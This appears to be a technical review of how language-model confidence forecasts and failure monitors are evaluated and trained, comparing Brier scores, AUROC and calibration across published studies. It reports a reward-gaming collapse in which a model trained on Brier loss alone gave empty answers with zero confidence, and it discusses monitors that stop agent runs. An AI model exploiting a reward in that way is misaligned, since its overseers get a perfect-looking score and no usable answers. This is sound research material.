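In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts for 87 open conjectures had a Brier score of 0.351. Forecasting the observed success rate for every conjecture scores far better, at 0.093, but gives no reason to try one conjecture before another.

Suppose a mathematician has time for 17 of the problems. The model solved four of the 17 with the highest forecasts. The constant forecast gives every problem the same value, so the mathematician would have to choose 17 at random, and those would include 1.8 solved problems on average. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the model solved only nine problems in all, but only the forecasts with the worse Brier score could help the mathematician choose.

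The difference in scores comes from the size of the model's forecasts, not their order. Dividing every forecast by six lowers the average to about 0.103 and the Brier score to about 0.090, slightly better than the constant forecast. The AUROC stays at 0.714, and the mathematician picks the same 17 problems.

The constant forecast is better, however, for deciding whether to attempt a problem at all. An operator who wants to attempt only problems with at least an even chance of success would attempt all 87 if they relied on the model's confidence, and would fail on 78. With the constant forecast, they would attempt none. The Brier score therefore identifies the better forecast for deciding whether to attempt these problems, but not for deciding which to attempt first.

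### Rare failures

On routine work, most runs succeed, and the monitor's job is to find the few that will fail. If 20 of 1,000 runs fail, forecasting a 0.02 probability of failure for every run gives a Brier score of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196.

A monitor gives 0.5 to ten of the failing runs and ten healthy ones, and 0.01 to the other 980. Its squared errors are:

- 20 runs at 0.5: 20 × 0.5² = 5.00
- Ten failing runs at 0.01: 10 × 0.99² = 9.80
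- 970 healthy runs at 0.01: 970 × 0.01² = 0.10

The squared errors total 14.90, so the Brier score is 0.0149. An operator who checks every run with a forecast of 0.5 catches half the failures, with a false-alarm rate of about 1% (10 of the 980 healthy runs). With the constant forecast, the operator catches no failures without checking every run. Yet the Brier score is only 0.0047 better than the constant forecast's, a difference many readers of a results table would ignore.

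A small error in the background forecasts can wipe out even that. If the monitor gives 0.08 instead of 0.01 to the 980 runs, its score becomes 0.0197, slightly worse than the constant forecast, although it still raises alarms on the same runs.

Squared error also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. Hoessly repeats an example in which an event has a 10% chance. A forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.1000, and a forecast of 25% has an expected score of 0.1125, which is worse. If the event is a failure and the operator investigates every run with at least a 5% risk, this run should be investigated, but only the 25% forecast would lead the operator to do so.

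Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, give a similar example from medicine. A fifth of patients have a dangerous condition that a mild treatment cures. One test detects 95% of the cases but clears only 50% of the healthy patients, and another detects 50% and clears 95%. If a positive result counts as a forecast of 1 and a negative result as 0, the Brier scores are 0.41 and 0.14. Replacing 1 and 0 with the actual probability of disease after each result narrows the gap to 0.139 against 0.117, but the second test still scores better even though it misses half the cases.

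Their alternative is net benefit:

net benefit = true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)

Both counts are shares of all patients, and t is the lowest risk at which treatment is worthwhile. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, t is 0.05. The sensitive test then has a net benefit of 0.169, compared with 0.098 for the other test. Assel and colleagues object only to using the Brier score to choose a test for clinical use, and they have used it themselves in the early stages of building models.

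In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a paper on language models that moderate content, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest log loss of the ranked models but missed the largest share of harmful items. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, so the problem isn't limited to the Brier score.

The compression of Brier scores also appears in real data. *TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 ways of inferring confidence from a model's output probabilities. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the model was right on only 86 of 817 questions, so a constant forecast would score 0.0942. All 21 methods had Brier scores between 0.091 and 0.094, while their AUROCs ranged from 0.435 to 0.661. The lowest AUROCs exaggerate the contrast, because the AUROC was computed from raw scores and the Brier score from fitted probabilities, and fitting can correct a score that ranks answers backwards. Among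 the methods that ranked answers in the right direction, the lowest AUROC was 0.537 and the highest was 0.661, but the Brier scores of those two methods were 0.094 and 0.093.

### Mixed base rates

A test set that mixes predictable and uncertain cases causes a further problem. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine such a set, with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time.

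| Forecaster | Even-odds questions | Rare events | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Somewhat better on even-odds questions | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

The second forecaster predicts every rare event but gets a worse Brier score overall than the third, who knows nothing about them. Perfect forecasts can lower the score on the rare events by at most 0.0475, whereas a partial improvement on the even-odds questions lowers the score on those questions by 0.10.

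An operator's workload might be split evenly between hard problems that fail half the time and routine jobs that fail one time in twenty. A developer who selects monitors by average Brier score will tend to choose one that is good at the hard problems. The operator probably watches those closely anyway, and may need the monitor more for failures nobody expects.

### Updating a forecast during an attempt

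Song and colleagues tested whether better Brier scores and better rankings go together in online forecasts. Under their prefix-only rule, their monitor, Sequential Bayesian Belief Tracking, takes an observation from each successive prefix. The observation can be a number, such as a probe's output, or a marker in the text. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" count as signs of correction, and words such as "double-check" count as signs of verification.

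The monitor assumes that an attempt is always in one of two hidden states, reliable (H) or unreliable (L), and updates their probabilities in two steps:

1. It allows for a change of state since the last prefix. A reliable attempt may have gone wrong, and an unreliable one may have recovered.
2. It multiplies the probability of each state by how often the new observation occurs in that state, then rescales the two results to add up to 1.

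The second step is simpler in terms of log-odds:

log [π_t(H) ÷ π_t(L)] = log [μ_t(H) ÷ μ_t(L)] + log [ℓ_H(o_t) ÷ ℓ_L(o_t)]

Here μ_t is the probability of a state before observation o_t, π_t is its probability after it, and ℓ is how likely the observation is in that state. Each observation adds evidence for one state or the other.

Suppose a monitor's forecast is 0.6 that an attempt is in the reliable state. Between prefixes, a reliable attempt has a 10% chance of becoming unreliable, and an unreliable one has a 5% chance of recovering. The forecast for the next prefix is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56, or odds of 1.27 to 1. If a correction marker then appears, and such markers are twice as common in the unreliable state, the odds halve to 0.64 to 1 and the forecast drops to 0.39.

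To estimate how common each observation is, the researchers label every prefix of a successful attempt as reliable and every prefix of a failed one as unreliable. These labels are crude, since a failed attempt may have started well, but they don't require anyone to mark individual steps. The filter also treats successive observations as independent evidence, although each prefix contains the previous one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false.

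The table shows results for a version that uses only numerical scores and for versions that use text markers.

| Problems and model | Brier score, scores only | AUROC, scores only | AUROC, text markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −0.182 | −0.107 | −0.004 |
| MATH-500 hardest level, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −0.156 | +0.017 | +0.110 |
| MATH-500 hardest level, Qwen3-14B | −0.123 | −0.024 | −0.021 |
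| RIMO-N (olympiad problems), R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −0.163 | −0.043 | +0.030 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic), R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −0.010 | −0.007 | +0.056 |

A negative number means a better result in the Brier column and a worse one in the AUROC columns. On AIME 2025, the monitor's Brier score improved by 0.182, but its AUROC was 0.107 lower than the best simple method's. Someone choosing by Brier score alone would have picked a monitor that ranks attempts worse than a simpler one does.

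However, the Brier columns use a moving average of the same scores as the baseline, while the AUROC columns use the best of several methods, including one that uses length. A moving average of raw scores isn't a fitted probability, so much of the Brier gain may come simply from turning scores into probabilities. Song and colleagues report that the comparison is less favourable in several settings when the baseline is a calibrated version of the last score.

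They also tested the ranking gains more strictly by comparing their monitor with an ordinary classifier given the same information from each prefix, including summaries of the scores, the length so far and the frequency of each marker. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the advantage of text markers fell from 0.110 to 0.069 but remained positive in 98% of 50 random splits of the questions. On the olympiad problems, the gains from grouping the model's internal activations disappeared, falling from +0.054 to −0.029 for one model and from +0.074 to −0.017 for the other. The 0.069 advantage is probably somewhat too high, because it uses the best version of the monitor in each split.

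In a further check, the researchers sampled four continuations from each of 120 prefixes of olympiad attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. About 33% of the continuations succeeded. The monitor's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.247, which was better than that of the raw scores, but their correlation with the share of successful continuations was −0.11. A constant forecast of 0.33 would have scored 0.222 or better. The monitor therefore improved on a poor baseline without identifying which prefixes were more likely to lead to success.

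The AUROCs in the table use the last forecast of each attempt, so they don't show whether a warning would have come in time.

### Errors that cancel in a pooled curve

Calibration curves can also hide errors. The next table shows 200 attempts at easy and hard problems, with 50 for each combination of forecast and difficulty.

| Forecast of success | Success rate, easy | Success rate, hard | Success rate, all |
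|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The pooled curve lies on the diagonal, and the ECE is 0. But the monitor's estimates are 20 points too low for every easy attempt and 20 points too high for every hard one. If the operator uses these estimates to stop attempts with less than a 55% chance of success, half of the 200 decisions are wrong. The operator stops 50 easy attempts that have a 60% chance and continues 50 hard ones that have a 50% chance.

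The pooled Brier score is 0.225. Forecasts equal to the four true rates would score 0.185, so ignoring difficulty adds 0.04 to the monitor's score. The Brier score includes this grouping loss, but nobody can separate it from ordinary uncertainty about the outcome without knowing the groups. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) developed a way to estimate part of it and found such losses in modern image and language networks, notably on data unlike their training data.

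*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) explains that a calibrated forecast tells the user how many events in a set will happen, but not which ones. That is enough for decisions if every event in the set matters equally. In the example, the forecasts add up to 110 successes, and 110 attempts succeed. But an operator who loses more from a failure on a hard problem needs separate totals for easy and hard problems, and those are wrong. The forecasts imply 55 successes in each group, whereas the easy problems have 75 and the hard ones 35.

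The pattern in the example is the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues found in language models. Groups can differ in other ways too. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports that a model that picks from lists of options had a pooled ECE of 0.073 over 1,065 items, but an average ECE of 0.143 across the separate groups. The model was underconfident by 0.05 with three to five options and overconfident by 0.22 with eleven or more. The group with three to five options contained 681 of the items, so it dominated the pooled figure. Some of the difference between the pooled and average ECE may be an artefact, because ECE tends to be too high in small groups, but that doesn't explain why the model was underconfident in one group and overconfident in another.

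A monitor can also be reliable for most agents but wrong for one. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines a monitor that stops a coding agent's run once its forecast of success or failure reaches 95%. The monitor was tested on ten agents attempting the same 500 tasks, and it always judged agents that were absent from its training data. Its errors were similar for most pairs of agents, with median differences of about two points for success forecasts and four for failure forecasts. But its success forecasts for GPT-5 mini were typically 14 points too high, and its failure forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6 were 11 points too high, even after a correction for each agent's overall success rate. Cao could not reproduce either error on a second benchmark, where the monitor never reached a success decision for the relevant agent.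 Each error may therefore be specific to one combination of agent and benchmark, and an operator could find it only by checking that combination.

One remedy is multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies it to forecasts of whether a model's answer is right. Multicalibration covers only the listed groups, and the monitor must be able to recognise them during the run. A question's subject is easy to recognise, but its difficulty is harder to judge.

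### What the defenders can recover

Defenders of the Brier score reply that ranking measures leave out at least as much. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether the forecast probabilities are meaningful. An operator who intervenes at a 5% risk of failure needs generations with a 5% forecast to fail about 5% of the time.

The Brier score can also favour more informative forecasts when ECE does not, as in Foster and Hart's rain example. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast in real data when they compared three kinds of confidence on 842 questions that small Qwen2.5 models had answered. The skill scores here follow from the 28% base rate.

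| Confidence | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 | 15% |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 | 25% |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 28% |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE because it stayed near the base rate. Agreement had the best Brier score, with twice the ECE but also twice the resolution, the term in Murphy's decomposition that measures how much success rates differ between forecasts.

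The decomposition can show that forecasts contain information even when their probabilities are badly wrong. For the 87 conjectures, the resolution shows that corrected forecasts would have about 11% less error than the constant forecast, although the skill score of about −280% suggests that the forecasts are worthless.

A skill score helps more when the numbers are sound but failures are rare. In the example with 1,000 runs, an improvement of 0.0047 becomes a skill score of 24%. A skill score can also correct the comparison by Paleka and colleagues if the analyst computes it separately for each kind of question. The forecaster who is perfect on rare events then has skill scores of 100% and 0%, averaging 50%, while the other has 0% and 40%, averaging 20%. A single skill score for the whole set would leave the two forecasters in their original order. Similarly, the analyst can detect errors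 that cancel between easy and hard problems only by decomposing the score within each group.

Hoessly also warns against treating a low skill score as proof of a poor forecaster. If every run had a 2% chance of failure, perfect forecasts would have a Brier score of 0.0196 and a skill score of zero, because no run would be more likely to fail than another.

Neither tool shows how many failures a monitor catches at a given number of false alarms. Compare monitor A, from the rare-failure example, with monitor B, which assigns a failure probability of 0.26 to 78 runs, including all 20 failures, and 0 to the rest.

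| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| False alarms | 10 | 58 |
| Brier score | 0.0149 | 0.0149 |
| Resolution | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |
| Skill score | 24% | 24% |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Both monitors are almost perfectly calibrated. Their AUROCs differ, but that doesn't determine which is better. An operator who can check only 20 runs would catch ten failures with A and about five with B, because B gives all 78 of its alarms the same forecast. But an operator who must catch every failure needs B.

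## What training on the Brier score does to confidence

Developers can also train a model on the Brier score by including it in the reward. Training then lowers the score in whatever way is easiest, which for an overconfident model is to reduce its confidence in every answer. This improves the probabilities but doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Most trials so far have used questions with one checkable answer, though developers can also train agents to predict the outcome of an episode.

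### A reward for being right and for knowing it

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the Brier loss from the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this method, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a right answer with stated confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
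|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

This seems to invite a trick. A model could give an answer it knows is wrong, state a confidence of 0 and avoid any Brier loss. The expected reward shows why the trick doesn't pay. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so stating the true probability p gives the highest expected reward, which is then p². With honest confidence, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0, while one with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average. Because p² rises with p, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

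The result depends on both parts of the reward. The table shows the expected reward for honest confidence under RLCR and two alternatives.

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier loss | Brier loss only | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.30 |
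| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the Brier loss alone, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores as well as one that is certain to be right, given with full confidence. Both score better on average than an answer whose correctness is uncertain. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy was 0%, and its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.

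The log score is also proper, but it has no upper limit. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

If a log score replaces the Brier score, the expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct, given with confidence p, falls as p rises from 0 to 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, and doesn't return to zero until p is about 0.65. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, therefore has a higher expected reward than one with a 20% or even a 60% chance of being correct. A larger reward for correctness narrows the range where this happens but cannot remove it, because the log penalty for uncertainty rises infinitely steeply near p = 0.

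Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a simple task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the log score, it gave an invalid answer nearly every time. When trained with the Brier score, it kept guessing, with an accuracy of 34.4% and an ECE of 0.02. On ordinary factual questions, the log-trained model did not collapse into invalid answers, and it was only slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the Brier-trained model.

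### What RLCR improved

The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B, a model without reasoning training. One training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model had good reason to be unsure. After each answer, the model wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with it and then stated its confidence.

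The table gives the results on ordinary HotpotQA questions and the averages for six other datasets. The classifier is a second language model, trained to judge the answers of the model in the row above it.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
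| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR lowered the Brier score to 0.21, from 0.37 with the correctness reward. A constant forecast equal to RLCR's accuracy would score about 0.235, so more than four-fifths of the improvement could have come from calibration alone. The ranking of answers also improved, but the answer-token probabilities of the model trained only on correctness ranked its HotpotQA answers slightly better still, with an AUROC of 0.72.

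The written analysis accounts for only part of the gain in calibration. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained only on correctness lowered its ECE slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

In a second experiment on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and raised the AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67. The separate classifier had the same ECE and a higher AUROC of 0.78.

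In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) independently tested an equivalent of RLCR's reward, which gives 2q − q² for right answers and −q² for wrong ones. On factual questions, the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed. The share of errors that were strongly overconfident, with confidence above 0.7, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The researchers also examined the model's layers and found that training mainly changed how the late layers turn an existing internal signal into a stated number. This fits the evidence from Kumaran and colleagues that models form an estimate of confidence before they state it.

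### Accuracy in practice

The derivation shows which policy earns the most reward, but training may not find that policy. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, varied the weight on the Brier loss and found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, with no setting that consistently improved both. One possible reason is that, at stated confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. When the model honestly states 5% confidence, a right answer earns 0.1 more, compared with 1 more under the ordinary reward, so training does much less to reinforce right answers on hard problems.

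Training on the Brier score can also lower accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. On GPQA's science questions, Wang and colleagues' RLCR model was right 17.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for a model trained only on correctness. Finlay and colleagues found a similar gap with a 30-billion-parameter model, 42.8% against 59.9%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so at least the 17.3% score probably reflects more than weaker reasoning.

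Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one model on written analyses of uncertainty before training it with RLCR on mathematics. On questions in other subjects, this model often found the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one sentence to the prompt to warn against this raised its accuracy in other subjects from 43.8% to 49.8%.

### Confidence values the model never tries

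Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence value only if the model sometimes states it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examines the values that models state before this training begins, which it calls the confidence prior. Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B each answered mathematics problems ten times. All three stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses, and their stated confidence clustered at the same high values whether their answers were right or wrong.

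The study then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and two related methods. During training, the ECE fell from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models' typical confidence moved closer to their average accuracy, but their confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

After RLCR training, accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. The hard-easy effect therefore persisted after training on a proper scoring rule.

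The cause is visible in the training rule. Let π_i be the probability that the model states confidence c_i, u_i the expected reward for stating it, and J the average reward over all the values the model might state. The push on that value's score inside the model is

π_i × (u_i − J)

A good value that the model rarely states has a large u_i − J, but the push towards it is small because u_i − J is multiplied by a tiny π_i. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model says 0.95 with probability 0.98 and 0.3 with probability 0.02. The expected Brier loss is 0.6325 for saying 0.95 and 0.21 for saying 0.3, yet the push towards 0.3 is only 0.008. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.106, about thirteen times as strong. In practice, the model writes eight responses per question, and in 85% of such groups it would never say 0.3.

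RLCR's benchmark results are better than the training curves suggest. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, it raised Qwen3-8B's average AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824. Some of the difference between the benchmark results and the training curves may arise because the training runs discarded questions that the model always or never solved, which are the easiest to rank.

Damani and colleagues' own results also suggest that the starting model matters. When they applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B, the ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.23 and the AUROC was only 0.58. In another test, they applied the Brier loss to the Qwen2.5 model already trained for correctness, but only to its analysis and confidence. This avoided the collapse to empty answers and brought the ECE down to 0.08, but the AUROC was 0.53 and the Brier score was 0.24, about the same as for a constant forecast. They suspected that the correctness training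 had left the model with too little variety in its outputs.

### Teaching a wider range first

The study of confidence priors proposes a stage of ordinary fine-tuning, CalibSFT, before the reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers calculate its success rate.
2. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between that success rate and its own result, 1 for right or 0 for wrong. If the success rate is 0.6, right answers get 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3.
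3. The researchers select equal numbers of responses for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model learns the target confidence from all the selected responses, but learns reasoning and answers only from the right ones.

If the success rate is 0.6 and the confidence targets are 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, the targets average 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. They match the success rate on average while still separating right answers from wrong ones. They are a compromise, because a right answer that the model could fully verify should get a confidence of 1. The reinforcement learning that follows can correct this.

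The table shows the averages for Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight in other subjects.

| Training | ECE, maths | Brier score, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other | Brier score, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.332 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.452 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.173 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.292 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.311 | 0.694 |
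| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.128 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.232 | 0.713 |

Outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone cut the Brier score by more than a third while making the ranking worse. The combination did best on every measure in the table. Starting from CalibSFT also improved the average ECE, Brier score and AUROC of four other training methods, though not on every benchmark. The ECE fell in 61 of the 80 pairings of method and benchmark.

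Another test shows how little the Brier score can reveal about such gains. The researchers looked for a confidence threshold that would, with 95% statistical assurance, keep errors to at most 10% of the accepted mathematics answers. Models trained with CoCA, one of the other methods, state their confidence before answering.

| Training | Brier score | AUROC | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.144 | 0.824 | 31.4% |
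| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.128 | 0.863 | 62.6% |
| CoCA | 0.163 | 0.807 | 0% |
| CalibSFT, then CoCA | 0.161 | 0.856 | 52.3% |

CoCA's Brier score improved by only 0.002, but the share of usable answers rose from none to about half. Part of the reason is that the original CoCA model gave more than half of its responses the same confidence value, and no threshold can separate them. A perfect ranking would have made 82% of the answers usable. Because the test mixed easy and hard benchmarks, some of the gain may come from telling the benchmarks apart.

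### Separate confidence before and after thinking

CalibSFT mixes the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of a particular answer in one number. Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, separates them by having the model state one confidence before it thinks and another after it answers. The target for the first is the share of 32 attempts at the question that succeed, and the target for the second is 1 if that particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward adds a squared-error term for each confidence to the usual reward for correctness.

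A lack of variety also made training everything at once fail. All 32 attempts at a question share the same target for the first confidence, so if the model states similar values each time, the rewards for that confidence barely differ. The rewards for correctness and for the second confidence vary much more, so they dominate the training. The first confidence collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained it alone at the start, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

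They compared CALIBER with RLCR and with a simplified CoCA, which states confidence only before thinking. These are the results on mathematics problems.

| Model and method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, RLCR | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.142 | 0.753 |
| 7B, simplified CoCA | 80.1% | 0.070 | 0.151 | 0.681 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.806 |
| 30B, RLCR | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.807 |
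| 30B, simplified CoCA | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.508 |
| 30B, CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.797 |

CALIBER clearly helped the smaller model, but for the larger one, RLCR had a slightly better Brier score and AUROC than CALIBER. The 30B results also show a difference in Brier score that ECE misses. The simplified CoCA and CALIBER have almost the same ECE, but CoCA's Brier score equals that of a constant forecast, and its AUROC is close to chance. All the mathematics results may be somewhat too favorable, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which checkpoint of each model to report.

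On questions from other fields, CALIBER had the lowest ECE in five of six comparisons but seldom had the highest AUROC. With the 7B model on GPQA, for example, it had a lower ECE than RLCR (0.093 against 0.149) but also a lower AUROC (0.585 against 0.601).

To test whether it matters which target each confidence is trained on, the researchers swapped the targets, training the first confidence on individual results and the second on success rates. The swapped version was slightly better calibrated for the 7B model on mathematics but worse on all other datasets. The gap was largest for the 30B model, but the swapped run had 400 warm-up steps rather than 100, so the targets may not be the only cause.

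The model's confidence before and after thinking also shows how much it learns from its own attempt. On mathematics, the 30B model's average confidence before thinking was 0.94 when it went on to succeed and 0.91 when it went on to fail. After thinking, the averages were 0.87 and 0.65. On SimpleQA, where it was right 5% of the time, its average confidence before thinking was 0.88 whether it went on to succeed or fail. Training on success rates in mathematics had not taught it to recognise factual questions it couldn't answer.

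### Rewarding the right order

In these trials, a reward that included the Brier loss reliably improved the average probabilities on the training subject. Whether ranking improved also depended on other factors, including how varied the confidence values were at the start and which targets were used.

Wang and colleagues therefore reward the order of the forecasts directly during the attempt. They interrupt an attempt at several points, have the model answer several times from each prefix, and count how often it is right. A probe estimates the chance of success at the same points. The reward for confidence is the probe's average estimate at prefixes where at least half of the answers were right, minus its average at the others.

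They compared this reward with two versions of the Brier loss, using the same probe and weight for each. The table gives the ECE on three sets of competition problems.

| Reward for confidence | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss at the end only | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.317 |
| Brier loss along the attempt | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.171 |
| Correct order along the attempt | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.123 |

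Accuracy differed by less than two percentage points on each set. Most of the improvement came from training at several points in the attempt, and switching from the Brier loss to the ordering reward added less.

This comparison measures calibration, so it doesn't show directly whether the ordering reward improved ranking. Votes among several attempts at the same problem give indirect evidence. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 74.8% for the model trained with the ordering reward. It fell from 68.3% to 67.5% for the RLCR model, although Damani and colleagues had found that such weighting helped their own RLCR model.

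## Does the forecast know the attempt or only the problem?

Wang and colleagues wanted confidence to reflect how an attempt is going. As the two programming tasks showed, a forecast can score well based only on a problem's difficulty. Researchers disagree about how far this explains the good results of early forecasts. Some find that a probe can predict the outcome from a model's activations within the first few tokens, and conclude that the model already has some information about whether its reasoning will work. Critics reply that the probe has only detected that the problem is hard.

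### Forecasts after four tokens

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) tested how early in a solution a model's activations predict whether its answer will be right. The study used 1,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, with half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each wrote one solution per problem, always choosing the most likely next token and stopping at 512 tokens. At ten points between 4 and 512 tokens, David trained a linear probe to make this prediction from the activations of the last four tokens.

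After four tokens, the average AUROC was 0.84. The best forecast from length and next-token uncertainty reached 0.59. David concludes that reasoning models assess their own chances of success almost immediately.

The mix of easy and hard problems makes a high AUROC easier to reach. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a forecaster who knew only which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77. When David scored the halves separately, the probe's AUROC after four tokens was 0.77 on the easy problems and 0.72 on the hard ones, so the probe picked up more than the split between the halves. But each half still mixes topics and levels, and with only one solution per problem, we can't compare two attempts at the same problem.

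The set of attempts also changes as the prefix gets longer. All 1,500 attempts reached four tokens, but only 566 reached 512, and these came disproportionately from hard problems. The probe's scores declined at longer prefixes, which David attributes to this change in the sample rather than to a weakening signal. The 566 attempts had also hit the token limit, so some may have failed because they were cut off.

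Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, similarly infer that the model "knows" from the first step of a solution whether its reasoning will succeed. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe of the activations at the end of that step had an AUROC of 0.787, while a classifier given the step's text had 0.59. But the activations also carry information about the problem statement, which the classifier was not given, so the problem's difficulty could explain some of the gap.

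Yuan and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, but only with probes on complete chains. In four non-reasoning models, wrong attempts had error scores 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher than right ones, based on 13 to 24 problems that had both right and wrong attempts. In the one reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, wrong attempts had lower error scores, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

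### Splitting the AUROC

Bulut shows why a pooled score cannot settle the matter. Every pair of a success and a failure comes either from the same problem or from two different ones, so

AUROC_pooled = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem.

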